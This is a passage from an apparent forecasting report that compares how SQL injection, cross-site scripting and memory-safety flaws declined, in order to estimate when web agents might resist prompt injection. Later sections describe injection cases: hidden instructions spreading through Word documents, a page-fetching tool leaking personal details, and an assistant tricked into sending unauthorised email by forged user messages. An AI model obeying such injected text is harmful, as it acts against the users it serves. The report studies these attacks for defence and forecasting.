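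Browser makers also tried to limit the damage when escaping fails. Under a Content Security Policy, which browsers began to support around 2011, a site sends a list of the scripts it permits, and the browser blocks all others. Many sites had scripts written directly into their pages, so they added an exception that allowed any script within the page, including an attacker's. Other sites permitted every script from a large outside host, including some that an attacker could misuse. A policy with either of these gaps gives little protection against XSS. Adopting a policy was optional and laborious, and it was easy to set one up ineffectively, so the number of sites that had one would have been a poor guide to their security.

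Trusted Types, which Google's Chrome browser introduced in 2020, deals with the form of XSS that Klein described. When a site turns it on, browser functions that might run text as code accept only special objects instead of ordinary text. A small part of the site's code creates these objects after checking the text, so reviewers can concentrate on that part instead of searching the whole site. Google's engineers have reported that XSS became very rare in applications built on internal frameworks that combine Trusted Types with context-aware escaping. Conditions at Google were favourable because the company controls its own frameworks and can require its developers to use them. Other sites have to choose to turn Trusted Types on, and other major browsers supported it only years after Chrome.

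Cross-site scripting still ranks first on the latest list of the most dangerous software weaknesses from MITRE, an American non-profit that catalogues security flaws.

### A study of twelve years of reports

In *Quo Vadis?*, Scholte, Balzarotti and Kirda examined whether a decade of warnings had made web developers more careful. They took the 39,081 flaws recorded from 1998 to 2009 in the US government's National Vulnerability Database and excluded 1,301 for which they could find no disclosure date. They searched the category labels and descriptions of the rest and found 5,222 cross-site scripting flaws and 4,810 SQL injection flaws, together roughly a quarter of the total.

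The researchers expected reports of SQL injection and cross-site scripting to follow a bell curve, rising slowly at first, then steeply as word spread, and falling as developers adopted the remedies. Reports were few until 2004 and climbed steeply until 2006, but they were about as numerous in 2009 as in 2006.

They then tested several explanations, including that developers had fixed the simple flaws and attackers had moved on to subtle ones. To check this, they searched published examples of attacks on 2,632 of the flaws for tricks designed to get past a defence. Most of the examples contained none, which suggests that most of the vulnerable applications did not check their input at all.

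The researchers also considered whether well-known products had improved while new and obscure ones kept the totals high. They classed an application as popular if it or its maker had a Wikipedia entry. SQL injection reports shifted towards less popular applications over time, but XSS reports did not. Reports of each flaw rose mainly because more applications had it, and few applications had it more than once.

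*Have things changed now?* (2012), a longer version of the paper by Scholte, Balzarotti and Kirda, also examines how quickly new reports followed earlier ones about the same application. This rate rose steeply until 2007 and then dipped slightly, which may be an early sign of improvement not visible in the totals.

To measure how long flaws go undiscovered, the researchers examined the change logs of the ten open-source applications most affected by each type of flaw. SQL injection flaws present since an application's first release were discovered after two years on average, compared with 4.33 years for XSS flaws. In 2009, nobody reported any SQL injection flaws dating from a first release in these applications. The researchers attribute the difference between the two types to the number of places a developer has to protect. Their data are consistent with this explanation, as vulnerable applications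 had an average of 4.88 input fields open to XSS and 3.45 open to SQL injection. However, the two-year average is based on little data, because the ten applications had only 22 SQL injection flaws dating from a first release between them.

The researchers found that applications with one of the two flaws tended not to have the other, and they suggest that developers had learned to prevent SQL injection but not XSS. This result deserves less weight because their sample seems to include only applications with at least one of the flaws. In such a sample, any application without SQL injection must have XSS, which produces a negative correlation regardless of what developers have learned.

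The classification seems sound. The authors checked 682 of the reports by hand and found that fewer than 3% were misclassified, though they could not measure how many flaws they had missed. The more serious limitation for a forecaster is that the data end in 2009, just before David C's estimate of the peak. They show that SQL injection reports had not declined 11 years after the Phrack article, but not how fast reports fell once the decline began.

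### Counts, shares and rates

The study counts reported flaws, and their number depends on how much software exists and how hard people search it, as well as on how carefully developers work. The count can therefore rise even as a flaw becomes less common per application and makes up a smaller share of all reported flaws. Suppose there are 1,000 web applications and half have a SQL injection flaw. Ten years later there are 10,000, and a tenth have one. The count has doubled from 500 to 1,000, while the rate per application has fallen from 50% to 10%. If reported flaws of every kind rose from 2,000 to 20,000 over the same period, SQL injection's share fell from 25% to 5%.

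Each of these figures can be distorted. If twice as many researchers search for a flaw, the count may rise sharply even though the software has not changed. A flaw's share of reports can fall because people have begun to find more of other flaws. Scholte and colleagues saw this happen to buffer overflows, an older kind of memory flaw, which lost their lead in the database when reports of XSS and SQL injection surged. Rates come closest to what a user wants to know, but calculating them requires a count of the applications, including those without flaws.

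Far more vulnerabilities are now reported each year. Scholte and colleagues had 39,081 flaws from twelve years, while the latest MITRE ranking of weaknesses draws on 39,080 records from a single year, according to *2025 CWE Top 25 Key Insights* (2025). XSS records rose by more than 3,000 from the previous edition, and SQL injection records by almost 1,000. MITRE attributes these increases partly to the growth in records overall and partly to changes in how it and others classify them, so they don't show that developers became more careless. The organisations that publish the records supplied a classification for 67% of them, up from 53% a year earlier.

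Doyle and Walden's *An Empirical Study of the Evolution of PHP Web Application Security* followed 14 widely used open-source applications from 2006 to 2010 and found that vulnerabilities per thousand lines of code fell by 29%, from 28.12 to 19.96. The figure covers all kinds of flaw, so it doesn't show when SQL injection or cross-site scripting declined. Scholte and colleagues found no drop in reports over a period that includes those years, but the two results are compatible, because an application whose rate fell by 29% would still have ended up with more flaws if its code grew by more than 41%.

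### One flaw, two measures

SQL injection's ranking in 2025 depends heavily on the measure used. MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses* (2025), which combines the number of reports with their severity, ranks it second, up from third the year before. MITRE (2025) also ranks weaknesses by the number of flaws that attackers are known to have exploited, using a catalogue that CISA maintains, and SQL injection is not in the top ten on that list. Only four exploited flaws in the year's data came from SQL injection, compared with 20 from a related weakness that lets attackers pass commands to the operating system.

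If a forecaster had defined low incidence as ranking outside the top ten, SQL injection would have met that definition by known exploitation, but not by reports, 27 years after the Phrack article. XSS would have met it by neither measure, though it also ranks lower for exploitation. It is first in the reports and tenth among exploited weaknesses, with seven exploited flaws.

Attackers' preferences explain part of the gap. OWASP, a non-profit that promotes web security, describes XSS as frequent but low in impact and SQL injection as infrequent but high in impact in *The Ten Most Critical Web Application Security Risks* (2025). Criminals who want to take over a server can use weaknesses that give them control more directly. SecurityBrief US concludes that XSS may receive more attention than it deserves.

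Exploited flaws are closer to what victims care about, but they are also an imperfect measure. CISA began its catalogue only in 2021, so it can't show when SQL injection dropped out of the top ten. The catalogue also counts flaws rather than victims, so the MOVEit flaw is a single entry even though it exposed thousands of companies. And a weakness can fall in the ranking because attackers have found an easier one, then may rise again once developers fix that one.

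Both MITRE rankings also rely on records that mostly describe flaws in widely installed products. A mistake in one company's own website usually never receives a record. This may explain why SQL injection is second in the ranking even though, in David C's view, it has become rare in websites. The ranking mostly reflects flaws spread across a large number of third-party products, many of them perhaps as obscure as the ones to which Scholte and colleagues saw SQL injection move.

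OWASP's own list comes closer to a rate. Contributors reported how many applications they had tested, more than 2.8 million in all, and how many had each weakness at least once. An application with 4,000 instances of a weakness counts the same as one with four, which keeps automated tools, which list every instance, from outweighing human testers, who tend to list a repeated flaw once. Injection fell from third place in 2021 to fifth in 2025. However, as heise explains, OWASP merged XSS into this category in 2021, and the category now combines 38 weaknesses. Its rank therefore doesn't show when SQL injection or XSS declined, and it may have fallen only because other problems grew.

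The rankings consistently show that old, well-understood mistakes are still a large part of the danger. Zorz (2026) reports in *CISA review makes the case for eliminating vulnerability classes* that 41.5% of the entries in CISA's catalogue belong to weakness types that have been on MITRE's list almost every year since 2019. Three of today's ten most common weaknesses would already have been unforgivable in 2007, by a standard MITRE proposed that year.

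The table gives the dates for both flaws, with low incidence on each of the two measures.

| Milestone | SQL injection | Cross-site scripting |
|---|---|---|
| Public description | December 1998 | February 2000 |
| Complete fix known | By December 1998 | 2000 for pages built on a server; arguably 2020 for pages built in the browser |
| Fix on by default in common tools | Between 2005 and 2015 | Between 2008 and 2013 for most inserted text; Trusted Types remains optional |
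| Low incidence: outside the ten most exploited weaknesses | By 2025, exact year unknown | Not by 2025 |
| Low incidence: outside the ten highest-ranked weaknesses in reports | Not by 2025 | Not by 2025 |

For three of the four entries on low incidence, a forecaster therefore knows only a minimum duration, about 25 years for XSS and 27 for SQL injection. Leaving out these cases, which statisticians call right-censored, would make declines look faster than they are, because only the flaw that had already declined would remain. The duration of the one completed case is also uncertain, since SQL injection may have left the top ten at any time before 2025. The decline took perhaps 15 years from the public description if SQL injection left soon after its peak, but more than 25 if it left only recently.

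## How long memory-safety flaws took to decline

A program has a memory-safety flaw if it can read or write memory outside the area meant for the task, or keep using an area after releasing it. While SQL injection and cross-site scripting mostly affect websites, memory-safety flaws affect the software underneath, including operating systems and browsers, which banks, hospitals and governments have used for decades.

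### How a buffer overflow works

Suppose a program reserves eight bytes of memory, called a buffer, for a user's name, with one byte per letter. The next byte records whether the user is an administrator, where 0 means no and any other number means yes. The program copies each name into the buffer without checking its length. When a user called Elizabeth signs up, the ninth letter, "h", is stored as the number 104 in the administrator byte, so the program treats her as an administrator.

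An attacker can do more by overwriting a return address. When a program calls a subroutine, it stores the address of the instruction to return to afterwards, often near the subroutine's buffers. Input too long for a buffer can overwrite this address and send the processor elsewhere, such as to instructions hidden in the input. As in SQL injection, text meant as data ends up controlling the program.

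Some languages make this mistake much easier than others. C, the language of most modern operating systems, doesn't record how much room a piece of text has, so programmers must check the length themselves. *Thirty Years Later* (Karger and Schell, 2002) contrasts C with PL/I, an older language that requires a maximum length for every piece of text. PL/I cuts off whatever exceeds that length, so a PL/I program would have stored "Elizabet".

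### The four milestones

In 1972, James P. Anderson's planning study for the US Air Force described an operating system that copied data without properly checking the addresses, which let a user overwrite part of the system and take control of the machine. The first well-documented attack came in November 1988, when the Morris worm spread across the internet partly by using a buffer overflow. In 1996, the hacker Aleph One published a step-by-step guide to exploiting buffer overflows in Phrack. Shostack + Friends Blog's *Buffer Overflows and History* (2008) credits the open discussion that followed with getting defences built into compilers and operating systems. A forecaster who counts from the 1996 guide instead of the 1972 study will measure the delay to any later milestone as 24 years shorter.

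Defenses against buffer overflows existed by the early 1970s. Karger and Schell found essentially no buffer overflows in the published security problems of Multics, an operating system of that period written mainly in PL/I. Its hardware also prevented data from being run as instructions, and its memory layout meant that an overflow would usually overwrite unused space instead of a return address. These features made overflows much less likely but not impossible.

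However, most memory-safe languages were unsuitable for low-level software. Microsoft (2019) explains that they typically rely on garbage collection, which reclaims unused memory while the program runs and adds too much overhead for the core of an operating system. Rust, which had its first stable release in 2015, avoids garbage collection by having the compiler check most uses of memory in advance. So 2015 is arguably a better date for the complete fix for low-level software.

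| Milestone | Memory-safety flaws |
|---|---|
| Public description | 1972, with a widely read guide in 1996 |
| Complete fix known | By the early 1970s in principle; arguably 2015 for low-level software |
| Fix on by default in common tools | From 1995, with Java, for many applications; not yet for low-level software |
| Low incidence: outside the ten highest-ranked weaknesses in reports | Not by 2025 |
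| Low incidence: under 20% of one product's flaws | 2025, for Android |

The fourth row uses MITRE's ranking, in which writing outside a buffer was still in the top ten in 2025, 53 years after Anderson's study.

### Defences that raise the attacker's cost

For most of this period, developers left the flaws in place and made them harder to exploit. One defence, the *stack canary*, is a secret number that the compiler places between a subroutine's buffers and its return address. An overflow that runs through to the return address also changes the number, and the program stops when it detects the change. Attackers found ways to read the number first, or changed other data instead. Elizabeth's extra letter never reaches the canary, so a canary would not have stopped it.

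*Non-executable memory* prevents the processor from running instructions stored in areas meant for data. Multics had this in the 1970s, but Karger and Schell noted in 2002 that many operating systems had only recently begun to use the equivalent feature of common PC processors. Attackers got around this defence by reusing instructions already in the program, at first whole routines and later short fragments chained together. A security researcher had demonstrated reusing whole routines in 1997, years before Windows gained the defence.

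*Address randomisation* loads a program at different addresses each time, so an attacker no longer knows where to find useful instructions. Attackers now often look for a second flaw that reveals an address. *Control-flow integrity* limits each jump in a program to destinations that the program's code allows. An attacker can still choose among those destinations, or change data without diverting any jump, as in Elizabeth's case.

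*Memory tagging* is a newer defence in which the processor labels each block of memory and each pointer to it, and blocks access when the labels differ. The version from the chip designer Arm has 16 possible labels, so a random guess succeeds about once in 16 tries. A wrong guess can crash the program and alert its owner. Researchers have shown that attackers can sometimes discover the labels.

Together, these defences often force an attacker to combine several flaws where one used to be enough. In July 2001, the Code Red worm infected 359,000 machines using only one buffer overflow in Microsoft's web server software. Microsoft's Matt Miller has described the aim as making reliable attacks harder and therefore more expensive to develop, according to PortSwigger's *Exploit mitigation can only go so far*. Each new protection can also slow products down and take up developers' time.

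Microsoft's *A proactive approach to more secure code* (2019) reports that memory-safety flaws made up about 70% of the vulnerabilities the company fixed and catalogued, a share that had barely changed in over a decade. ThreatDown gives a similar figure for serious flaws in Chromium, the open-source basis of Google's Chrome browser. These shares show that code review, training and automated checks had not made memory-safety flaws rarer relative to other flaws. They don't measure whether canaries or address randomisation worked, because a flaw counts the same whether it takes an hour or months to exploit.

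### Android and the removal of the flaw

Memory-safe languages prevent most of these flaws. Around 2019, Google's Android team began to prioritize these languages, mainly Rust, Java and Kotlin, for new code, while leaving most of the old C and C++ in place. Google (2024) and Vander Stoep's *Rust in Android* (2025) report the resulting shares. The counts for 2019 and 2022 come from ThreatDown.

| Year | Memory-safety share of Android's vulnerabilities | Number of memory-safety vulnerabilities |
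|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 76% | 223 |
| 2020 | Above 70% | Not given |
| 2021 | Above 70% | Not given |
| 2022 | Below 70% | 85 |
| 2023 | Lower than in 2022 | Slightly more than in 2022 |
| 2024 | 24% | 36, projected from 27 by September |
| 2025 | Below 20% | Not given |

The projection for 2024 is consistent with the figure of fewer than 50 that The Hacker News (2025) gave a year later.

The drop in memory-safety flaws' share of Android vulnerabilities somewhat exaggerates the improvement. If the counts and shares cover the same flaws, vulnerabilities of other kinds rose from about 70 in 2019 to about 114 in 2024. Had they stayed at 70, the memory-safety share in 2024 would have been 34% instead of 24%. But the number of memory-safety flaws still fell by 84% in five years, after decades of little visible progress across the industry. Google acknowledges that parallel work on the old code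 may have contributed to the decline.

Vander Stoep estimates that Android's C and C++ code has historically had about 1,000 memory-safety vulnerabilities per million lines, compared with 0.2 for its Rust code. The Rust figure is based on one flaw, which the team fixed before release, in about 5 million lines. An estimate based on one flaw is imprecise, but the upper limit of a standard 95% confidence interval is still only about 1.1 per million lines. A fairer comparison would also account for the code's age, because people have had less time to find flaws in the Rust code.

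That one flaw was a buffer overflow in "unsafe" Rust, a mode in which the programmer takes over some of the compiler's checks. About 4% of Android's Rust code is written in this mode. The flaw would not have been exploitable on devices with Android's default memory allocator, which surrounds large blocks with inaccessible memory so that an overflow crashes the program. Developers who adopt a memory-safe language therefore still have reason to keep the older defences.

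Rust was also easier to adopt because it saved the team work. Rust changes spent about 25% less time in review than C++ changes, and the team had to withdraw medium and large ones about a quarter as often. Most earlier defences made products slower or development more expensive, which gave companies a reason to delay adopting them.

### Why changing only new code is enough

Android's old C and C++ code became safer with age because people kept finding and fixing its flaws. Google's explanation assumes that the lifetimes of flaws follow an exponential distribution, in which every remaining flaw has the same chance of discovery each year, however old it is. If the mean lifetime is m years and nobody adds new flaws, the share remaining after t years is

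share remaining = e^(−t/m)

Google uses a mean lifetime of 2.5 years for flaws in its own projects. At that rate, a program with 1,000 hidden flaws would have about 135 left after five years and 18 after ten. A study of other projects found a mean of 4.1 years, which would leave about 296 after five years and 88 after ten.

Rewriting old code is therefore often a poor use of time. Five-year-old code has 3.4 to 7.4 times fewer flaws per line than new code in the same language, so a developer prevents more flaws by writing the next feature in Rust. Google also simulated a program that doubles in size every six years and takes ten years to move its new code to safe languages. By the end, the number of flaws had fallen sharply, even though the amount of unsafe code had grown.

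### Measured lifetimes of flaws

The formula depends on flaws being found at a steady rate, and researchers have disagreed about whether searching depletes them. Rescorla, in *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, could not rule out that the rate of discovery in a given program stays constant for years. In that case, fixing flaws would barely reduce the number left for attackers.

In 2006, Ozment and Schechter's *Milk or Wine* examined how long vulnerabilities lasted in OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers have long made security a priority. They collected 140 vulnerabilities reported over 7.5 years and searched the code's history for when each was introduced and repaired. The first version they studied already contained 87 of them. These older flaws had a median lifetime of at least 2.6 years, which is only a minimum because the data are right-censored.

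Reports of the older flaws fell from 58 in the first half of the study to 28 in the second. This is good evidence of a decline, although the researchers could not measure how hard people were searching. The decline was also slow, with the daily rate of reports falling by about half over the study in the only statistical model that fitted the data acceptably. An exponential distribution with a mean of 4.1 years would have produced a fall of 84%, and the researchers found that exponential models did not fit. Android's rapid decline may therefore be a poor guide to other software.

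In *Does OpenBSD and Firefox’s Security Improve with Time?*, Shi, Zou and colleagues extended the OpenBSD record to 22 years. They found that OpenBSD kept getting more secure, but that today's developers do not necessarily write more secure code. This suggests that the improvement came more from fixing flaws than from better coding habits.

The 4.1-year mean lifetime comes from Alexopoulos, Brack and colleagues (2022), in *How Long Do Vulnerabilities Live in the Code?*. They linked 5,914 vulnerabilities in 11 open-source projects, all written mainly in C or C++, to the changes that fixed them. They estimated when each flaw appeared by averaging the dates of the lines that its fix changed or that surrounded the fix. When tested on 1,171 flaws with known origins, the method was often wrong by years for a single flaw but overestimated the average lifetime by only 117 days.

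The average lifetime of a flaw ranged from about two years in Chromium to almost nine in tcpdump, a tool for inspecting network traffic. In the projects where this could be tested, memory flaws lasted no longer than other kinds. An exponential distribution fitted the data well up to a lifetime of about 14 years, which supports Google's formula for these projects.

The average age of the flaws fixed each year rose by about 43 days per year. Developers were probably still adding flaws about as fast as they fixed them. The rise could also mean that they were adding fewer, leaving mostly old ones to find, but Alexopoulos and colleagues consider this less likely because the distribution of ages would then have changed shape, and it stayed exponential. For Android's numbers to fall, developers had to add fewer new flaws as well as fix old ones.

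### Faster discovery with AI

Alexopoulos and colleagues also examined fuzzers, an earlier advance in automated discovery. Fuzzers feed software huge numbers of unusual inputs until something breaks, and open-source projects began using modern versions widely around 2016. The researchers expected the average age of fixed flaws to rise while fuzzers cleared out old flaws, and then to fall. They saw no such effect in the Linux kernel by 2020. One fuzzer had helped fix more than 3,000 Linux bugs, but most never received a vulnerability record, and new techniques kept exposing old flaws in already-tested parts of the kernel.

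AI models now search for such flaws too. In 2024, Google's Big Sleep agent found a memory flaw in SQLite, a widely used database, before the faulty code reached an official release. The lifetime study ends in 2020 and the Android figures in 2025, so neither can show whether AI changed the overall pace of decline in 2026. A rise in reports alone wouldn't be enough to show this either.

If a program gains 100 flaws a year with a mean lifetime of 4.1 years, about 410 are present at any time. If AI cut the mean lifetime to one year, that number would fall to about 100. This would require fast repairs as well as fast discovery. If AI found 1,000 old flaws in a year and the maintainers could fix only 300, attackers with similar tools could still exploit the other 700. A forecaster should therefore track how old flaws are when developers fix them and how long users take to install the fixes.

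### High-stakes use while the flaw remained

Organisations trusted computers with payments, medical records and military work while memory-safety flaws were still common. They installed fixes, separated important machines from the internet, kept backups and accepted some losses. The benefits were large, and for many tasks no memory-safe system was available.

Some of the losses were severe and affected many users at once. In May 2017, the WannaCry worm exploited a memory flaw in Windows and disrupted at least 80 of the 236 NHS trusts that run hospitals and other health services in England. Microsoft had released a fix two months earlier, but many organisations had not installed it. Hospitals continued to use Windows after the attack.

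The use of a technology for high-stakes work is therefore weak evidence that it is secure. Companies may give web agents access to bank accounts long before the agents meet the limits for tiers 2 and 3, so a forecaster who counted such deployments would date the milestone too early. Waiting for the underlying flaw to disappear could put the date too late, because the limits apply to expected loss. Defences that stop enough attacks, or keep the damage small enough, could bring agents within those limits while the flaw remains common.

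## From past timelines to a starting estimate for agents

Before looking at how well today's agents resist attacks, a forecaster needs a prior, a starting estimate based on how similar problems have fared. The obvious sources are the histories of SQL injection, cross-site scripting (XSS) and memory-safety flaws, although only SQL injection has become rare by any industry-wide measure.

### Years between milestones

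The table gives the years between the four milestones for each flaw. A plus sign marks a right-censored interval, meaning it had not ended by the last observation, in 2025 for the old flaws and December 2026 for prompt injection. Low incidence again means ranking outside MITRE's top ten weaknesses. The timeline for prompt injection starts on 12 September 2022, when Willison published the post that named it.

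| Interval | SQL injection | Cross-site scripting | Memory-safety flaws | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public description to complete fix | 0 | 0 for pages built on a server; 20 for pages built in the browser | About 0 in principle; 43 for low-level software | 4+ |
| Complete fix to on by default | 7 to 17 | 8 to 13 for most inserted text; 5+ for Trusted Types | 23 for many applications; 10+ for low-level software | Not begun |
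| On by default to low incidence | Up to 20 by known exploitation; 10+ by reports | 12+ | 30+ | Not begun |
| Public description to low incidence | 15 to 27 by known exploitation; 27+ by reports | 25+ | 53+ | 4+ |

Common tools took at least seven years to adopt a complete fix once one existed. The fixes took between zero and 43 years to appear, so prompt injection's four years without a fix are weak evidence of how much longer one will take.

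### Estimating from unfinished cases

Medical researchers have the same difficulty when a trial ends while some patients are still alive. Their usual solution is the Kaplan–Meier estimate, which gives the share of cases still unfinished after t years:

S(t) = the product of (1 − d/r) over every time up to t at which a case ended

Here r is the number of cases under observation just before that time, and d is the number that ended then.

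Suppose SQL injection left the ten most exploited weaknesses 15 years after its public description. All three flaws were observed for at least that long, so r is 3, d is 1, and an estimated two-thirds of such flaws are still common after 15 years. The estimate then stays at two-thirds because no other flaw has declined. If SQL injection left the list only in 2025, after about 26.5 years, r is 2 because XSS has not been observed for that long, and the estimate falls to a half. A forecaster who discarded the censored cases and used the earlier date would conclude that every such flaw declines within 15 years.

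One of the three flaws declined within 20 years, so a standard 95% confidence interval for the share of flaws that do so runs from 1% to 91%, which is too wide to rule out much.

To estimate the chance that a flaw will decline in the next few years, a forecaster can assume that decline is equally likely in any year. The yearly rate is then the number of declines divided by the total years of observation, or 1/(15 + 25 + 53) = 1/93. This gives a 10% chance of decline within ten years, with a 95% interval from 0.3% to 45%. Leaving out the censored cases would raise the rate to 1/15 and the chance to 49%. By the reports measure, none of the flaws has declined, so the best estimate of the rate is zero.

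The choice of cases is a worse problem than their number. People remember SQL injection and buffer overflows because they lasted, and a flaw that compilers eliminated within three years would hardly appear in a history of security. The sample is therefore biased towards slow declines. The same developers and frameworks were also often responsible for both web flaws, so the three cases provide less information than independent ones would.

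### Three positions on a complete fix

The estimate applies to agents only if prompt injection has a similar cause to the old flaws and a fix would spread in a similar way. David C disputes that the causes are similar. Parameterised queries work because a database engine already separates commands from values, but a language model only predicts the next token and gives developers no such separation to build on.

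David C prefers to treat prompt injection as a "confused deputy" problem, in which a program is tricked into using its privileges on behalf of someone who lacks them, much as a clerk might be tricked into paying a forged invoice from the company's account. Developers can usually repair a confused deputy in ordinary software, but he calls language models "inherently confusable" and argues that designers can only reduce the likelihood and impact of an attack. If he is right, the interval from description to complete fix may never end for prompt injection. He says only that there is a good chance of this.

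OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) explains the company's doubts about a complete fix by comparing prompt injection to scams and social engineering, which nobody expects to eliminate. OpenAI expects to work on the problem for years. Its stated goal is for users to trust an agent as they would a highly competent, security-aware colleague. An agent could meet this human-parity standard without a complete fix.

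The security technologist Bruce Schneier has become somewhat more hopeful about defending against prompt injection. In a January essay quoted in Berkman Klein Center's *Why AI Keeps Falling for Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026), he and Barath Raghavan wrote that resistance "requires fundamental advances in AI science". In July, Schneier's *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) still described prevention as impossible "in the general case", but said developers were getting much better at blocking the attack in specific cases.

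These positions can be true together, and agents could still meet the limits for tiers 2 and 3. Those limits permit one successful hijacking per 1,000 or 10,000 targeted tasks, so a forecaster needs to know whether the impossibility claims rule out rates that low.

### What the impossibility claims rest on

One argument concerns the way models represent text. A language model converts each token into a list of numbers called an embedding, and the word "send" gets the same embedding whether it comes from the user or from a hostile page. Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, ask how well anyone could recover the source of a text from its representation inside the model. If half the text is trusted, the lowest possible error rate is

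error = ½ × (1 − TV)

where TV, the total variation distance, is 0 if trusted and untrusted text look identical inside the model and 1 if their representations never overlap. With a TV of 0.98, even a perfect classifier would mislabel 1% of cases. The researchers then argue that training can cover only finitely many of the countless ways to phrase an attack, so it can't guarantee that the model will handle the rest correctly.

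The argument shows that training alone provides no guarantee. But a trained model may still behave correctly on phrasings it never saw, and the argument doesn't establish a minimum failure rate. The proof also assumes that trusted and untrusted text still overlap after the model has processed their context, which better training might change. In a small test by Pant and colleagues, two open models refused the harmful requests in all five kinds of attack.

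Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues (2026), in *The Defense Trilemma*, prove a different limit, on filters that rewrite each input before the model reads it. Suppose every input has a danger score and is safe if the score is below 1. The filter leaves safe inputs alone, however close to 1 they score. If it also treats similar inputs similarly, it can't suddenly change an input that scores exactly 1, so at least one unsafe input gets through. The proof is correct, but it covers only filters that never make sudden changes. It doesn't apply to filters that reject suspicious pages outright, changes to the model's training or architecture, or human review.

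*Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025) makes the broadest claim, extending Gödel's incompleteness theorem to AI systems of every architecture. Vassilev, a scientist at the US standards agency NIST, considers statements of the form "every program that outputs this prompt is longer than n". Some of these are true, but no checker can prove them. If one could, a short program could search for the proof and print the prompt, which would make the statement false. Vassilev concludes that some harmful prompt will get past any finite set of rules.

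This last step is doubtful, because a filter can block a prompt without proving anything about the length of programs. A filter that accepts only ten fixed requests is finite and blocks every harmful prompt, although few people would want to use the product. The paper is also mainly about jailbreaking rather than prompt injection. The practical advice in NIST's June 2026 announcement of the proof doesn't depend on the disputed step. NIST recommends constant testing, frequent updates and preparation for quick recovery, to make a new attack cost more than attackers can afford.

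*AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026) presents the most serious argument for a forecaster, because a better architecture would not remove the difficulty it describes. Suppose an email requests a travel refund and states that the head of department has approved it. The email contains no hidden command, and the refund is proper if the claim is true. If the agent can't check the claim, a genuine request and a forged one look the same, so the agent must pay both with the same probability p and will refuse the genuine one with probability 1 − p. To meet the tier 2 limit on such requests without help from safeguards, the agent would have to refuse at least 99.9% of the genuine ones.

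Forged claims also worked in an experiment where an automated attacker wrote emails to an assistant whose user had not authorised it to send anything. The assistant sent an email in 96.7% of scenarios when the attacker could revise its text, compared with 0.67% for unrevised emails. The most common trick was to forge an earlier message from the user.

Checking the claim, for instance by verifying a digital signature or asking the head of department, removes the dilemma. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian accept this and do not claim that every deployment will include requests the agent can't check. Human clerks face the same problem, so companies require them to call a known number before making a large payment. This suggests that the highest tiers will depend on ways to check claims as well as on better models.

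In reply to the broader claims, a commenter on Schneier's post argued that models with another architecture might not confuse trusted and untrusted text. Pant and colleagues agree, and list processing the two separately among the designs their theorem doesn't cover. An early design of this kind, *ASIDE* (2025), marks data by rotating its embeddings. It lowered attack success rates in single-exchange tests, which are much simpler than a long web task.

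None of these arguments rules out reducing the attack success rate to 1 in 10,000 for an agent that can check the claims it acts on. They do make a complete fix less likely, which matters most to owners who can't tolerate any hijacking. Memory-safety flaws became much harder to exploit while they were still common, and the same could happen with prompt injection.

### Updating every agent at once

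Fixes can reach users faster for web agents than for older software, which is a reason to expect agents to become secure sooner. Developers had to remove SQL injection site by site, whereas a handful of companies run the models behind most web agents. After its automated attacker found a new class of injections in 2025, OpenAI trained a more resistant model and rolled it out to all users of its Atlas browser. Willison (2026) describes a flaw in Claude's tool for fetching web pages that an attacker could use to leak personal details through the links the tool followed. Anthropic fixed the flaw for all users by stopping the tool from following links in fetched pages.

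The old flaws also declined faster where one company controlled the code, as with memory-safety flaws in Android and XSS in Google's own applications. Both cases suggest that central control can shorten adoption from decades to a few years.

But central control only speeds up the delivery of a fix, and prompt injection still has no complete fix. A flaw in Copilot for Word let hidden instructions copy themselves from document to document. Microsoft had 144 days to work on it, yet Willison found no mitigation that covered the whole class of attack. In *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas* (Nolan, 2025), security researcher Charlie Eriksen says that red-teaming catches obvious failures but doesn't change "the underlying dynamic".

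An update can also make an agent less secure. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, reports that training on more injection attacks made agents easier to hijack, and that a large collection of attacks may mostly repeat a single one. A vendor that released a model weakened in this way would make every user's agent less secure on the same day.

A forecaster should therefore greatly shorten the adoption interval but barely shorten the wait for a fix. This adjustment would have removed nearly all the delay for SQL injection, where the fix was available from the start, but it would have left the 43 years before Rust for low-level memory flaws.

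### Problems that people manage without solving

OpenAI's comparison with scams points to a different reference class. Phishing, spam and payment fraud will never have a complete fix, since each depends on deceiving someone. People still rely on email and bank transfers for important business because banks and email providers keep the losses tolerable.

Payment fraud is the most encouraging example in this class. European credit transfers already meet the average limit for tier 3. Banks achieve this with spending limits, authentication and monitoring, none of which makes account holders harder to fool. An agent's provider could use similar controls. However, a low average level of fraud in human payments is only partly reassuring about agents, because a single text may hijack thousands of them.

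Spam resembles prompt injection in how it is fought, because a large email provider can update its filter for every mailbox at once. But spam is a poor guide to high-stakes use, because a missed spam message wastes only a few seconds of the reader's time. Spam also shows that security forecasts can be too optimistic, since Bill Gates predicted in January 2004 that it would be solved within two years, and it was not.

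The history of phishing is less encouraging, since even trained staff still fall for it after decades of effort. Companies manage it mostly by limiting what an attacker can do with one stolen password.

Adversarial examples in image recognition are a more pessimistic reference class, because thirteen years of study have not produced a general solution. In 2013, researchers showed that changing an image too slightly for a person to notice could make a neural network mislabel it. As with prompt injection, the weakness lies in a trained network, and an attacker can search automatically for inputs that exploit it. Bhatt and colleagues cite later work that guarantees correct answers within certain limits, and other work suggesting that making a network more robust may make it less accurate.

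Adversarial examples may be too pessimistic a reference class for agents, because companies had little reason to solve that problem. *SecInfer* (2025), which proposes a defence against prompt injection, reports that many companies now test language models extensively for prompt injection before release but rarely do the same for adversarial examples. Criminals can steal money more easily through a hijacked agent than through a mislabelled photograph, so vendors have a stronger incentive to protect agents.

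### A rule based only on the problem's age

If no reference class seems convincing, a forecaster can fall back on how long the problem has already lasted. For a problem that has lasted n years,

chance that it lasts at least m more years = n / (n + m)

The rule assumes that the present is a random moment in the problem's lifetime. Let T be the problem's total duration and u the fraction that has passed, so that n = uT. The problem lasts at least m more years if T is at least n + m, which means u is at most n/(n + m). If u is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, this has probability n/(n + m).

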